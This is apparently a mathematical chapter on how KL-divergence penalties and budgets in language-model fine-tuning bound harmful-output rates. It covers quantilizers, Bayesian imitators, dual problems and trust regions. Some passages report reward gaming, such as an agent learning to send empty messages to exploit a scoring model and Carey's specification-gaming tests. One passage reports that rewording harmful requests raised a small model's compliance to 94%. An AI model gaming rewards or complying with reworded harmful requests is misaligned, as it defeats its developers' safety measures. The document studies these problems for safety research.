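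## Bounds on the rate of harmful outputs

Each output counts as either 0 (harmless) or 1 (harmful), so the harmful-output rate has no heavy tail. A limit on KL divergence from the reference policy therefore implies some limit on the rate, whatever reward the developers used. But the implied limit is weak when harmful outputs are rare under the reference policy.

### The coin-flip bound

Suppose the reference policy produces a harmful output with probability p. Another policy π is within δ nats of it and has a harmful-output rate of q. If we record only whether each output is harmful, each policy becomes a biased coin. The full KL divergence equals the divergence between the two coins, plus the average divergence within the harmful outputs and within the harmless ones. The second part is never negative, so

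kl(q || p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ δ.

This bound follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that discarding information can't increase KL divergence. We can't tighten it without knowing more than p and δ, because a policy that raises the total probability of harmful outputs to q, while keeping relative probabilities the same among harmful outputs and among harmless ones, has a divergence of exactly kl(q || p).

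For a reference policy that produces harm once in a million outputs, the largest permitted rates are:

| KL from the reference (nats) | Coin-flip bound | p + √(δ/2) | p + √(2δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 7.1% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 22% | 45% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 71% | no limit |
| 10 | 76% | no limit | no limit |

Even a KL divergence of 0.1 nats allows harmful outputs to become 12,000 times as common. To guarantee that their rate stays below ten in a million, the divergence must be at most 0.000014 nats.

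A simpler and slightly looser form shows why:

q ≤ (δ + log 2) / log(1/p).

The bound depends on the reference policy's rate of harmful outputs, p, only through its logarithm, so a much safer reference policy helps little. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, lowering p from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the permitted rate from 9.5% to 5.9%. Developers also have to establish p, and showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million outputs, none of them harmful.

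### The Pinsker version

The last two columns of the table come from Pinsker's inequality. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses the weaker of these two bounds for a company that fine-tunes its model on data from users, some of it harmful. The proposed method trains the model to imitate the parts of each example that a separate guardrail model rates as safe, and penalizes KL divergence from the original model on the other parts. The paper's theorem limits the fine-tuned model's harmful-output rate to the original model's rate, plus √(2δ), plus the guardrail's worst-case miss rate.

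The appendix derives the sharper term √(δ/2) but then uses the looser one "for tidiness." The guardrail term is also unnecessary, since an earlier lemma in the same proof bounds the whole harmful-output rate without it. Getting δ from the training loss is harder, because the paper's formula divides by the smallest unsafe score the guardrail gives any part of the text. If the guardrail gives even one part an unsafe score near zero, the limit on δ is enormous.

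Pinsker's inequality is less loose when harmful outputs are common. With p = 10% and δ = 0.1, it gives an upper bound of 32% on the rate of harmful outputs, compared with 26% from the coin-flip bound.

The coin-flip bound also gives a minimum divergence for any measured change in the harmful-output rate. In the paper's tests on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, a small Llama model gave unsafe responses 9.8% of the time before fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning on entirely harmful data, the rate was 96.7%, so the model's average divergence from the original on those requests must have been at least 2.1 nats. With the proposed method, the rate was 10.6%, much lower than the theorem could guarantee at any plausible divergence.

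### What the exact tilted optimum adds

The tilted optimum satisfies a stronger condition than a limit on KL. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it makes no output, or set of outputs, more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference model. At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so if the reference model produces harmful outputs at a rate of one in a million, the optimum's rate is at most about 2.2%. At β = 0.2 the bound is 0.015%. At β = 0.05 it exceeds 100% and so gives no limit.

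The worst case occurs when harmful outputs earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Usually the other outputs earn something too. Let r̄ be the reference policy's average reward for the prompt. By Jensen's inequality, the tilted optimum's normalizing constant Z is at least exp(r̄/β), so an output's probability rises by a factor of at most

exp( (r − r̄)/β ).

If r̄ is 0.5, the limit at β = 0.1 falls from 2.2% to 0.015%. At the exact optimum, a harmful output can become more likely only if the reward function scores it above average.

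This protection does not extend to approximate optima. A policy whose penalized objective is within ε of the maximum is within ε/β nats of the tilted optimum, so the coin-flip bound applies with the tilted optimum as the reference. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the distance is at most 0.1 nats. The policy's harmful-output rate can then reach 1.2% even if the tilted optimum's rate is one in a million, and 11% if the tilted optimum's rate is 2.2%.

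Guaranteeing at most ten harmful outputs in a million would require an ε of 0.0000014, again assuming that the tilted optimum produces one in a million. At the fast rate of 1/(βε), reaching that ε takes about 7 million samples, ignoring constant factors, compared with 1,000 for ε = 0.01.

Some algorithms in the theoretical literature avoid this problem by construction. If a learner clips its reward estimate to between 0 and 1 and outputs the exact tilted policy for that estimate, no output becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference policy, however wrong the estimate is. A neural network trained by gradient steps has no such guarantee.

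The tilted optimum does not minimize harm either. If the reference policy sometimes produces harmful outputs, so does the tilted optimum, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that any policy with a lower rate of harmful outputs must then have a lower penalized objective. By the suboptimality identity, removing all harmful outputs from a tilted optimum that produces them at rate b, while keeping the rest in proportion, lowers the penalized objective by β log(1/(1 − b)). This is only 0.0022 when β = 0.1 and b = 2.2%, so a developer with a reliable harm detector would lose very little of the objective by using it to filter outputs.

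### Conditions that limit every output

If no output is more than M times as likely under π as under the reference policy, then π's rate of harmful outputs, q, is at most M times the reference policy's rate, p, however harm is defined. Best-of-n sampling satisfies this condition with M = n, so best-of-64 can raise a rate of one in a million to at most 64 in a million.

Rényi divergences connect this condition to KL. They form a family with an order α, in which order 1 is KL and order ∞ is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. For any order above 1, Hölder's inequality gives

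q ≤ ( p exp(D_α) )^((α − 1)/α),

where D_α is the divergence of π from the reference policy. At order 2, exp(D_α) is the coverage coefficient 1 + χ². *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds D_α for best-of-n sampling by log( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) ) / (α − 1). For n = 64 and p = one in a million, the resulting limits are:

| Order | Divergence, at most (nats) | Harmful-output rate, at most |
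|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 3.17 | 27% |
| 2 | 3.47 | 0.57% |
| 4 | 3.70 | 0.05% |
| ∞ | 4.16 | 0.0064% |

All four rows describe the same policy. The divergences differ by less than one nat, but the bounds on the rate of harmful outputs differ by a factor of more than 4,000.

**Quantilizers.** *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a decision rule that Jessica Taylor designed around the ratio condition. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, so it makes no action more than 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and its expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. The rule is optimal among strategies that meet this limit on cost. Its KL divergence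 from the base distribution is 2.3 nats, but a KL limit of that size alone would allow the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to rise to 20%.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. It divides true performance into the reward the designers wrote down and a hidden part they left out. Suppose the hidden part is never positive and averages no worse than −*k* over human demonstrations. A 0.1-quantilizer then loses at most 10*k* from it on average, and no strategy has a better guarantee. If the hidden part can also be arbitrarily large and positive, very good actions could offset disastrous ones in the human average, and only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. A harmful-output rate avoids this problem because harmless outputs count as 0 and can't cancel harmful ones.

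Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. Agents that maximized the reward did badly by the true measure in all three, and quantilizers did better. A 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than imitation at a hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were networks that learned from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem.

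**Near access-freeness.** Copyright researchers face the same mathematical problem, with copying in place of harm. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" model whose training data excluded the work in question. A model is k-near access-free if its divergence from the safe model is at most k bits for every prompt and every protected work. If divergence is measured by the largest log ratio, the model's chance of copying the work is at most 2^k times the safe model's.

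They also prove a bound for KL that applies when the log ratio between the model's and the safe model's probabilities is close to its average for nearly all of the model's outputs. Suppose the KL, which is that average, is 10 bits (6.9 nats), and the log ratio is within 20% of it for all but 0.1% of outputs. The other 99.9% of outputs are each at most 2^12 times as likely as under the safe model. An event with a probability of one in a million under the safe model then has a probability of at most 0.41% + 0.1%, or about 0.5%. With the same KL but no concentration condition, that probability could be as high as 55%.

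The policies that attain the coin-flip bound violate this condition badly. At 0.1 nats, such a policy has a log ratio of 9.4 on the 1.2% of its outputs that are harmful and slightly below zero on all the others, so none of its outputs is near the average. Developers can test for concentration by sampling outputs and computing their log ratios, without defining harm. But the fraction of exceptions enters the bound directly, and showing that this fraction is below one in a million again takes millions of samples.

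### When the reference is an imitation

All these bounds depend on the reference policy's own rate of harm. Developers may trust a reference model because it imitates people who would never do a certain thing, but the model will generally still do it at some nonzero rate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates.

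Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training an imitator makes KL(people || imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(π || imitator) small, but neither limits KL(π || people). Suppose the imitator gives a probability of one in a million to an action people never take, and otherwise matches people. KL(people || imitator) is then only 0.000001 nats. A policy with KL(π || imitator) within 1 nat can still take that action 9.5% of the time, which makes KL(π || people) infinite.

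Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows why a good imitator might leave such openings. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another in which the demonstrator behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then starts pursuing the agent's reward. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2^−20, about one millionth, of the first one's weight. Past data can't separate the two, because their predictions have been identical so far. After the event, a policy can follow the reward-seeking hypothesis with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues.

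More training data helps very little, because it rules out only events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. How dangerous this is depends on whether near-maximal reward requires unsafe behavior and whether the agent is capable enough to find that behavior. The result also assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which no real system is.

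To see whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without instruction tuning, played the student and served as the reference policy. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. A hard limit built into the agent, rather than a penalty, kept its KL divergence from the reference policy to at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole 256-token conversation.

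With 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to send empty messages. These made empty replies likely, and the scoring model gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few messages. Once the transcript contained a run of empty messages, the reference model assigned high probability to another, so continuing to send them added little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent sent empty messages only part of the time. GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model's conversations over the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

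A policy that always does something the reference does once in 22,000 conversations has a divergence of 10 nats from the reference. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than from the model of that behavior. This evidence is indirect, since nobody can compute the agent's divergence from the people who wrote the training data. The experiment also doesn't test one step of the theory, because silence's simplicity did not come from maximizing reward.

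The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis, much as PEPO takes the lowest probability across an ensemble. If the true demonstrator is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the demonstrator. The imitator's probabilities sum to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the remainder. Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator for a large model.

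### Tokens and turns

The teacher experiment shows why the total divergence matters more than the average per token. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the KL budget, the divergence per token fell, but empty messages did not become less frequent. With a budget of 20 nats, they became more frequent.

By the chain rule, divergence adds up over the model's turns in a conversation, as it does over the tokens of one response. The user's messages add nothing if the user would respond the same way to the same text from either model. At 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token response has a divergence of 0.5 nats, which permits the rate of a harm to rise from one in a million under the reference policy to 5%. Over ten such turns, the divergence is 5 nats. This permits a rate of 49% even if the reference policy's rate for the whole conversation is only ten in a million, and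 nearly all of the divergence could come from one early choice.

Probability ratios also multiply across successive choices, so an agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately to each of ten choices can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses the chain rule to limit copying. At each token, the method blends the predictions of a powerful "risky" model with those of a safe model trained on openly licensed text. Among the blends whose KL divergence from the safe model is within a cap, it chooses the one closest to the risky model. Any unused allowance carries over to later tokens. The experiments used caps from 0.1 to 20 nats per token, which allow a total of 20 to 4,000 nats over 200 tokens.

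Such a total limits copying only if the copied text is sufficiently unlikely under the safe model. A 50-token passage with 3 nats of surprise per token under that model has probability exp(−150). With a total of 20 nats, the simpler form of the coin-flip bound limits the chance of copying this passage to 14%. A cap of 1 nat per token gives a total of 200 nats, and the theorem then permits copying every time. At that cap or above, the evidence for any protection is experimental.

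With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model, He and colleagues found settings that removed at least 75% of its excess copying relative to the safe model. The best of these scored 0.53 for factual precision, compared with 0.09 for the safe model alone. A version that caps the largest probability ratio, and so has a worst-case guarantee, produced more fluent text for a given amount of copying but was less factual. They also found that copying tends to begin early in a response, so their method reduces the initial allowance when the prompt looks like text that the risky model has memorized.

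### Averages over prompts

The coin-flip bound also holds for averages. If δ is the average divergence over a set of prompts, and p and q are the average harmful-output rates over the same set, then kl(q || p) is at most δ, because kl is jointly convex in the two rates.

The average KL divergence can be small even if the model has changed completely on a few prompts. Raising a prompt's harmful-output rate from one in a million to 100% takes 13.8 nats, so an average of 0.1 nats allows the model to produce harm every time on 0.7% of prompts if its behavior on the rest is unchanged. The problem is worse when dangerous requests are rare in the data. If they make up one training prompt in a thousand, an average of only 0.01 nats allows 10 nats on each of them, enough to raise their harmful-output rate from one in a million to 76%. Measuring the divergence separately on dangerous requests would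 reveal such a change.

The bound also applies only to the prompts on which developers measured p and δ. Latif and colleagues rewrote a standard set of harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, complied with 28% of the original requests but 94% of those rewritten in the worst style, which misrepresented the request. A policy could stay very close to that model in every style and still be unsafe in the worst one.

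To improve safety, Latif and colleagues trained a model with a system prompt that asked it to refuse harmful requests. They then tested it without the prompt, since people who download an open model may not use one. As with thinking mode, the two settings count as different policies, so a small KL divergence with the prompt does not limit the rate of harmful outputs without it.

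## A penalty or a budget: two ways to limit divergence from a fixed reference

Instead of charging for divergence from the reference policy, developers can cap it. The cap is a KL budget δ, and the problem becomes

maximize E_π[r] subject to KL(π || π_ref) ≤ δ.

The penalty and the budget are nearly equivalent for exact optima, but they differ in practice because developers fix either the penalty weight β or the budget δ in advance, and the other then depends on the reward. People often treat the two as interchangeable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, writes the training objective with a penalty but describes much of the research as a study of how to use a "KL budget".

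### The Lagrangian and its dual

To connect the two problems, charge a policy β for each nat over the budget and credit it β for each nat unused:

L(π, β) = E_π[r] − β ( KL(π || π_ref) − δ ) = J_β(π) + βδ.

This function is the Lagrangian, and β, which can't be negative, is the constraint's multiplier. For a policy within the budget, the Lagrangian is at least as large as the reward. So for any β, the Lagrangian's maximum over all policies is an upper bound on the reward that the budget allows. The maximum of J_β is β log Z, which makes the bound

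g(β) = βδ + β log E_π_ref[ exp(r/β) ].

The dual problem is to find the β with the lowest bound. That bound equals the best reward within the budget if the original problem is concave and meets Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a divergence strictly below the budget. Both conditions hold for every positive budget because expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, KL divergence is convex, and the reference policy has a divergence of zero.

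The slope of g is δ − KL(π*_β || π_ref), so g reaches its minimum at β*, the value of β whose tilted optimum diverges from π_ref by exactly δ nats. If every tilted optimum diverges by less than δ, β* is zero. In both cases, the multiplier times the unused budget is zero at the optimum, which is the complementary slackness condition.

In the example where the reference policy answers correctly 1% of the time, the match is:

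| Budget δ (nats) | Matching β | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 58% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 93% |
| 4.61 or more | 0 | 100% |

The multiplier is also the rate at which reward increases as the budget grows. With a budget of 2 nats, another 0.1 nats raises accuracy by about two percentage points.

*Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) solves the same problem with the sign reversed, to find a portfolio's worst expected profit when the true distribution lies within a KL ball around an estimated one. The solution is also an exponential tilt, with its strength set so that the tilted distribution's divergence from the estimated one equals the ball's radius. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that the problem has a closed-form solution when the reference distribution is normal and the objective is linear. For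 a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ_r, minimizing g gives β* = σ_r / sqrt(2δ) and a gain in reward of σ_r sqrt(2δ).

### Proofs of the equivalence

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, every penalized optimum is also optimal under a budget equal to its own KL divergence, and every budget optimum is also optimal for some penalty. They describe the result as standard. Their proof assumes one prompt, finitely many responses and no restriction on the policy.

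In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) prove a similar result for a different constraint. They keep the KL penalty and add a limit on how far the mix of perspectives in a model's answers may diverge from a target mix. Their proof uses Slater's condition to obtain a multiplier, then complementary slackness to show that the divergence at the optimum equals the limit. A limit of zero is an exception, because in general no finite penalty forces an exact match.

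They also show that a larger penalty never increases the divergence it penalizes, and the argument carries over to KL from the reference policy. Let π₁ and π₂ be optimal at β₁ and β₂, with β₂ larger. Each policy does at least as well as the other under its own coefficient. Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves

(β₂ − β₁) ( KL(π₁ || π_ref) − KL(π₂ || π_ref) ) ≥ 0.

### Transferring a guarantee

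For approximately optimal policies, the suboptimality identity gives an exact relation. Let π* be the tilted optimum at β*, with divergence δ. For any policy π,

β* KL(π || π*) = ( E_π*[r] − E_π[r] ) + β* ( KL(π || π_ref) − δ ).

If π stays within the budget and its reward is within ε of the best the budget allows, the last term is at most zero. The divergence of π from π* is therefore at most ε/β* nats, and its penalized suboptimality is at most ε. A budget guarantee thus implies a penalized guarantee of the same size, and the earlier conversions to harmful-output rates and other averages apply. If π exceeds the budget by ν nats, the bound on its divergence from π* rises to ε/β* + ν.

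These limits require a positive multiplier. With a budget of 5 nats in the 1% example, β* is zero and many different policies are optimal. Some spread probability across all the correct responses, while others use the spare 0.39 nats to favor a few of them. Even a guarantee with ε = 0 doesn't rule out any of these policies.

Conversely, a policy can be nearly optimal under the penalty and still exceed the matching budget. At β = 0.2, that budget is 2.09 nats. The earlier learner that overestimated the reward for a correct answer by 0.1 has a penalized suboptimality of only 0.0055, but it diverges from the reference policy by 2.68 nats. Compared with the policy that is optimal under the penalty, its reward is 0.112 higher and its divergence penalty is 0.118 higher, so the two differences almost cancel in the penalized objective.

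Pinsker's inequality limits the excess. For rewards between 0 and 1, the identity implies

KL(π || π_ref) ≤ δ + ε/β + (1/β) sqrt( ε/(2β) ).

In the example, the right side limits the excess to 0.61 nats, close to the actual 0.59. With ε = 0.0001, the limit falls to 0.08 nats, so a developer could stay within 2.09 nats by training with a slightly larger β whose optimum has a divergence of about 2.01 nats.

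A guarantee for a KL-penalized objective also holds under a KL budget, without loss, if the budget equals the policy's own divergence. By the comparator inequality, a policy whose penalized objective is within ε of the maximum earns at most ε less reward than any policy no further from the reference. Gölz and colleagues use the case ε = 0 to extend a result about true reward from a budget to a penalty. They assume that people have different preferences and that each person's comparisons follow a Bradley-Terry model with sharpness parameter b. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons. With unlimited data and b = 5, it achieves at least 39% of the highest average utility available within a KL budget. The penalized version achieves at least the same fraction of the highest average utility available within a budget equal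 to its own divergence.

Gölz and colleagues also construct a case where ordinary reward-based training does far worse within a budget of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The reference policy gives each of two responses almost half the time and a third very rarely. The budget is enough to move nearly all probability to either common response, but too small to make the third common. The learned reward ranks the two common responses in the wrong order, so the policy gives the worse one almost every time. Its average utility can be smaller than the best available by a factor that grows exponentially with b.

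### The scale of the reward

Doubling every reward has the same effect on the penalized optimum as halving β. In the 1% example at β = 0.2, doubling the rewards raises the KL divergence from 2.09 to 4.56 nats and accuracy from 60% to 99.6%. Under a budget of 2.09 nats, it leaves the optimal policy unchanged and only raises the multiplier from 0.2 to 0.4.

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-PCL*, prefer a constraint to a penalty because a penalty coefficient needs tuning for each task, and again during training as the policy improves and encounters different rewards.

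Developers can reduce the problem by normalizing the reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) scale the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses. But normalization doesn't determine the divergence, which also depends on the shape of the reward distribution. At β = 1, a normally distributed reward with variance 1 gives a divergence of 0.5 nats, while the 0/1 reward in the 1% example, scaled to the same variance, gives 4.56 nats.

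Dierking and colleagues distinguish a fixed coefficient from a fixed tolerance in the same way. Suppose the target is an even split between two perspectives, one of which earns 3 more units of reward than the other, and the ordinary KL penalty is very weak. With a coefficient of 1 on divergence from the target, their formula gives the better-rewarded perspective 95% of answers. A tolerance of 0.1 nats would cap it at 72%, however large the difference in reward.

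### When one problem has an optimum and the other does not

When rewards are unbounded, maximizing reward within a divergence budget can have an optimum even if the penalized objective has none. In the earlier example of an exponentially distributed reward with mean 1, the penalized objective has no maximum when β is 1 or less, but there is an optimum for every budget. Budgets of 1 and 7.6 nats raise the mean reward to 3.1 and 11, respectively. Penalties with β equal to 1.47 and 1.10 give the same optima, so a wide range of budgets corresponds to a narrow range of β. Lowering β from 1.10 to 1.01 increases the divergence from 7.6 to 95 nats.

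Breuer and Csiszár identify a case in which the budget problem has a finite best value that no policy achieves. For example, suppose the density of rewards under the reference policy is proportional to exp(−x)/x⁴ for x above 1. The tilted optimum then exists only for β of at least 1, and its divergence is at most 0.146 nats. With a budget of 1 nat, policies can have an average reward arbitrarily close to 2.35 by giving a tiny probability to enormous rewards, but none reaches it. The dual still gives the correct value, although the tilted optimum at the dual's multiplier has an average reward of only 1.5.

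When rewards are heavy-tailed, neither a penalty nor a budget keeps the best achievable value finite. *What's in a ball?* (2015) calls this a major drawback of using KL divergence to measure model risk.

### A budget for each prompt or for the average

Training with one β for all prompts corresponds to setting a budget on the average divergence across prompts. The optimal policy then diverges most from the reference on prompts where each additional nat of divergence adds the most reward. Setting a separate budget for each prompt generally requires a different β for each.

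Suppose the reference policy is correct 50% of the time on half the prompts, the easy ones, and the other half are like the 1% example. At β = 0.2, the tilted optimum uses 0.65 nats on easy prompts and 2.09 on hard ones, an average of 1.37, and its overall accuracy is 80%. If every prompt instead had its own budget of 1.37 nats, accuracy would reach 100% on the easy prompts with half the budget unused, but only 45% on the hard ones. Overall accuracy would be 72%.

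Setting a separate budget for each prompt gives up some reward for a guarantee that holds on every prompt, including rare dangerous ones. Dierking and colleagues describe the same difference for their constraint, which sets a target mix of perspectives. By convexity, a model that meets the target on each prompt also meets it overall, but the reverse is false. A model could answer every question one-sidedly and still match the target overall if it favored different sides on different questions. Their theorem covers the per-prompt constraint, but their training method uses the one pooled across prompts.

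### Policies that a model can represent

The equivalence proofs allow a policy to assign any probabilities to responses, but a neural network can represent only some policies. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the same parameters shape a model's responses to many prompts, so training can't optimize each prompt separately. The set of policies the model can represent is also generally not convex, so Slater's condition no longer guarantees this equivalence.

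Consider a developer who must choose among three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | KL from the reference (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | 0.60 |
| C | 4 | 0.80 |

With a budget of 2 nats, the best choice is B. But no value of β makes B the best choice under a penalty, because B beats A only if β is below 0.05 and beats C only if β is above 0.1. As β falls past 0.075, the penalized choice jumps from A to C. The dual gives an upper bound of 0.65 on reward, while B achieves 0.60, so the duality gap is 0.05.

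Randomization can close this gap. If the developer draws each response from A or C with equal probability, the average reward is 0.65, and the combined policy's divergence is at most 2 nats because KL divergence is convex.

The penalty-to-budget direction needs no convexity, as long as the comparison includes only policies that the model can represent.

### Coefficients that change during training

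Since the slope of g is δ minus the current divergence, developers can search for β* by raising the coefficient when the divergence is over budget and lowering it when the divergence is under. Ziegler and colleagues adopted a rule of this kind because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. After each measurement, they updated

β ← β (1 + 0.1 e), where e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

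The KL coefficient can change by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. One set of experiments used a KL target of 8 nats for five runs of a small model trained to write positive text.

Such a rule pushes the divergence toward the target, whereas a budget only caps it. With a target of 5 nats in the 1% example, the tilted optimum's divergence never exceeds 4.61 nats, so the rule keeps lowering β toward zero. Until the divergence reaches 5 nats, the penalty then does almost nothing to stop the model from collapsing onto a few correct responses.

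*Pixelis* (2026) adds terms for the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, as in a PID controller. It targets a divergence of 0.15 per token, aims to keep it between 0.10 and 0.20, and limits β to between 0.001 and 100. The paper reports that this settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional rule. The target amounts to 15 nats over a 100-token response, which is too much to give a useful guarantee about rare harms.

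Nachum and colleagues calculate the coefficient directly. They sample episodes from the anchor policy, weight each by exp(R/λ), where R is its total reward and λ is the coefficient, and estimate the divergence of the resulting tilted policy. A line search then finds the λ for which this estimate matches the chosen limit. The derivation assumes deterministic dynamics and no discounting, but they found that the method still worked well in experiments that violated these assumptions. Their anchor is a delayed copy of the policy being trained, but the calculation also applies to a fixed reference.

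Because this method reweights N samples, its estimated divergence can't exceed log N. Nachum and colleagues use the last 100 episodes, which caps the estimate at 4.6 nats. Matching a budget of 10 nats for a single prompt would take at least 22,000 samples. In the 1% example, 100 samples contain no correct answer 37% of the time, and the estimate is then zero whatever the coefficient.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β for each training example, based on an estimate of how the policy would behave under a slightly larger or smaller coefficient. Because β differs across prompts, the resulting policy is no longer the optimum for any single average budget. More generally, a theorem that bounds ε at a fixed β doesn't cover a run in which β keeps changing.

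### What each method guarantees in advance

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, fixing β limits the divergence of the exact optimum before anyone knows the reward function:

KL(π*_β || π_ref) ≤ min( 1/β, 1/(8β²) ).

The 1/β limit holds because moving away from the reference can gain at most 1 in reward. The other limit holds because the variance of a reward in this range is at most ¼. The divergence is at most 0.5 nats at β = 0.5, 3.1 nats at β = 0.2, and 10 nats at β = 0.1. For a policy whose penalized objective is within ε of the optimum, the 1/β limit becomes (1 + ε)/β.

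Under a fixed β, proxy reward must also rise by at least β per nat of divergence, less ε. A budget doesn't require this. Suppose all responses are equally good and the proxy differs between them only through normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. At β = 0.1, the penalized optimum diverges from the reference by 0.00005 nats. Under a budget of 5 nats, the optimum diverges by all 5 and gains only 0.003 in proxy reward, because rescaling the reward doesn't change which policy is optimal under a budget, even when the scale is informative.

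The same difference affects true reward. In the earlier example of sub-Gaussian proxy error with σ = 0.1, a β of 0.1 limited the loss relative to the reference policy to 0.05 + ε. A budget of δ limits that loss to σ sqrt(2δ) + ε, so δ must be at most 0.125 nats to give the same guarantee.

For rare harms, a penalty with a known β still gives a stronger guarantee at its exact optimum, because it limits probability ratios. At β = 0.2, a harm with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference can rise to at most 0.015%. A budget of 2.09 nats can have the same optimum, but the budget alone guarantees only that the rate is below 19%. The ratio limit also applies to the budget's optimum, with β* in place of β, but developers don't know β* until they have solved the problem.

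The coin-flip bound covers every policy within the budget, however poorly it optimizes the reward and whatever the reward's scale. Under a penalty with fixed β, a developer who doesn't know ε has no comparable limit until someone measures the trained policy's divergence.

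## Trust regions around the previous policy

A KL budget measured from the reference policy limits how far training can move a model in total. Many reinforcement learning algorithms instead limit each update's divergence from the previous policy, the model just before that update. This makes training more stable, but the allowed region moves with the model, so the distance from the original model can keep growing as long as training continues.

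### The policy-improvement bound

An algorithm has to judge a new policy using data from the previous one. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) bound the resulting error. The advantage of an action is how much more reward the previous policy would collect by taking that action now than by choosing as it normally does. A new policy's total discounted reward equals the previous policy's plus the discounted sum of the advantages of the actions the new policy takes in the states it visits. The algorithm has no data from those states yet, so it uses the states the previous policy visited instead. This gives an estimate L(π), called the surrogate.

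Suppose the two policies choose different actions with probability at most α in each state. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement but not for later ones, so its error is of order α². Since α² is at most the KL divergence, Schulman and colleagues obtain

reward of π ≥ L(π) − C max_s KL(π_old || π), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, not the penalized suboptimality. If π is the previous policy, the right side equals that policy's reward. An algorithm that maximizes the right side in every round therefore never makes the policy worse.

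The theoretical coefficient C allows only tiny updates. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it is 39,600 per nat. By Pinsker's inequality, an update whose largest divergence in any state is K can raise the surrogate by at most ε sqrt(2K)/(1 − γ). For any ε, the bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if K is below (1 − γ)²/(8γ²), which is 0.000013 nats at γ = 0.99.

Schulman and colleagues replace the penalty with a constraint because the theoretical coefficient makes the steps too small and a better coefficient is hard to choose reliably. They also limit the average divergence over states, because limiting it in every state is impractical. Their experiments allowed an average divergence of 0.01 nats per update, about 800 times the largest value for which the bound can guarantee improvement. The theorem also doesn't account for errors in estimating the advantages, so its guarantee doesn't extend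 to the practical algorithm it motivates.

In tests on simulated robots, TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk. A similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient did well on the easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward, even after the researchers tuned its step size.

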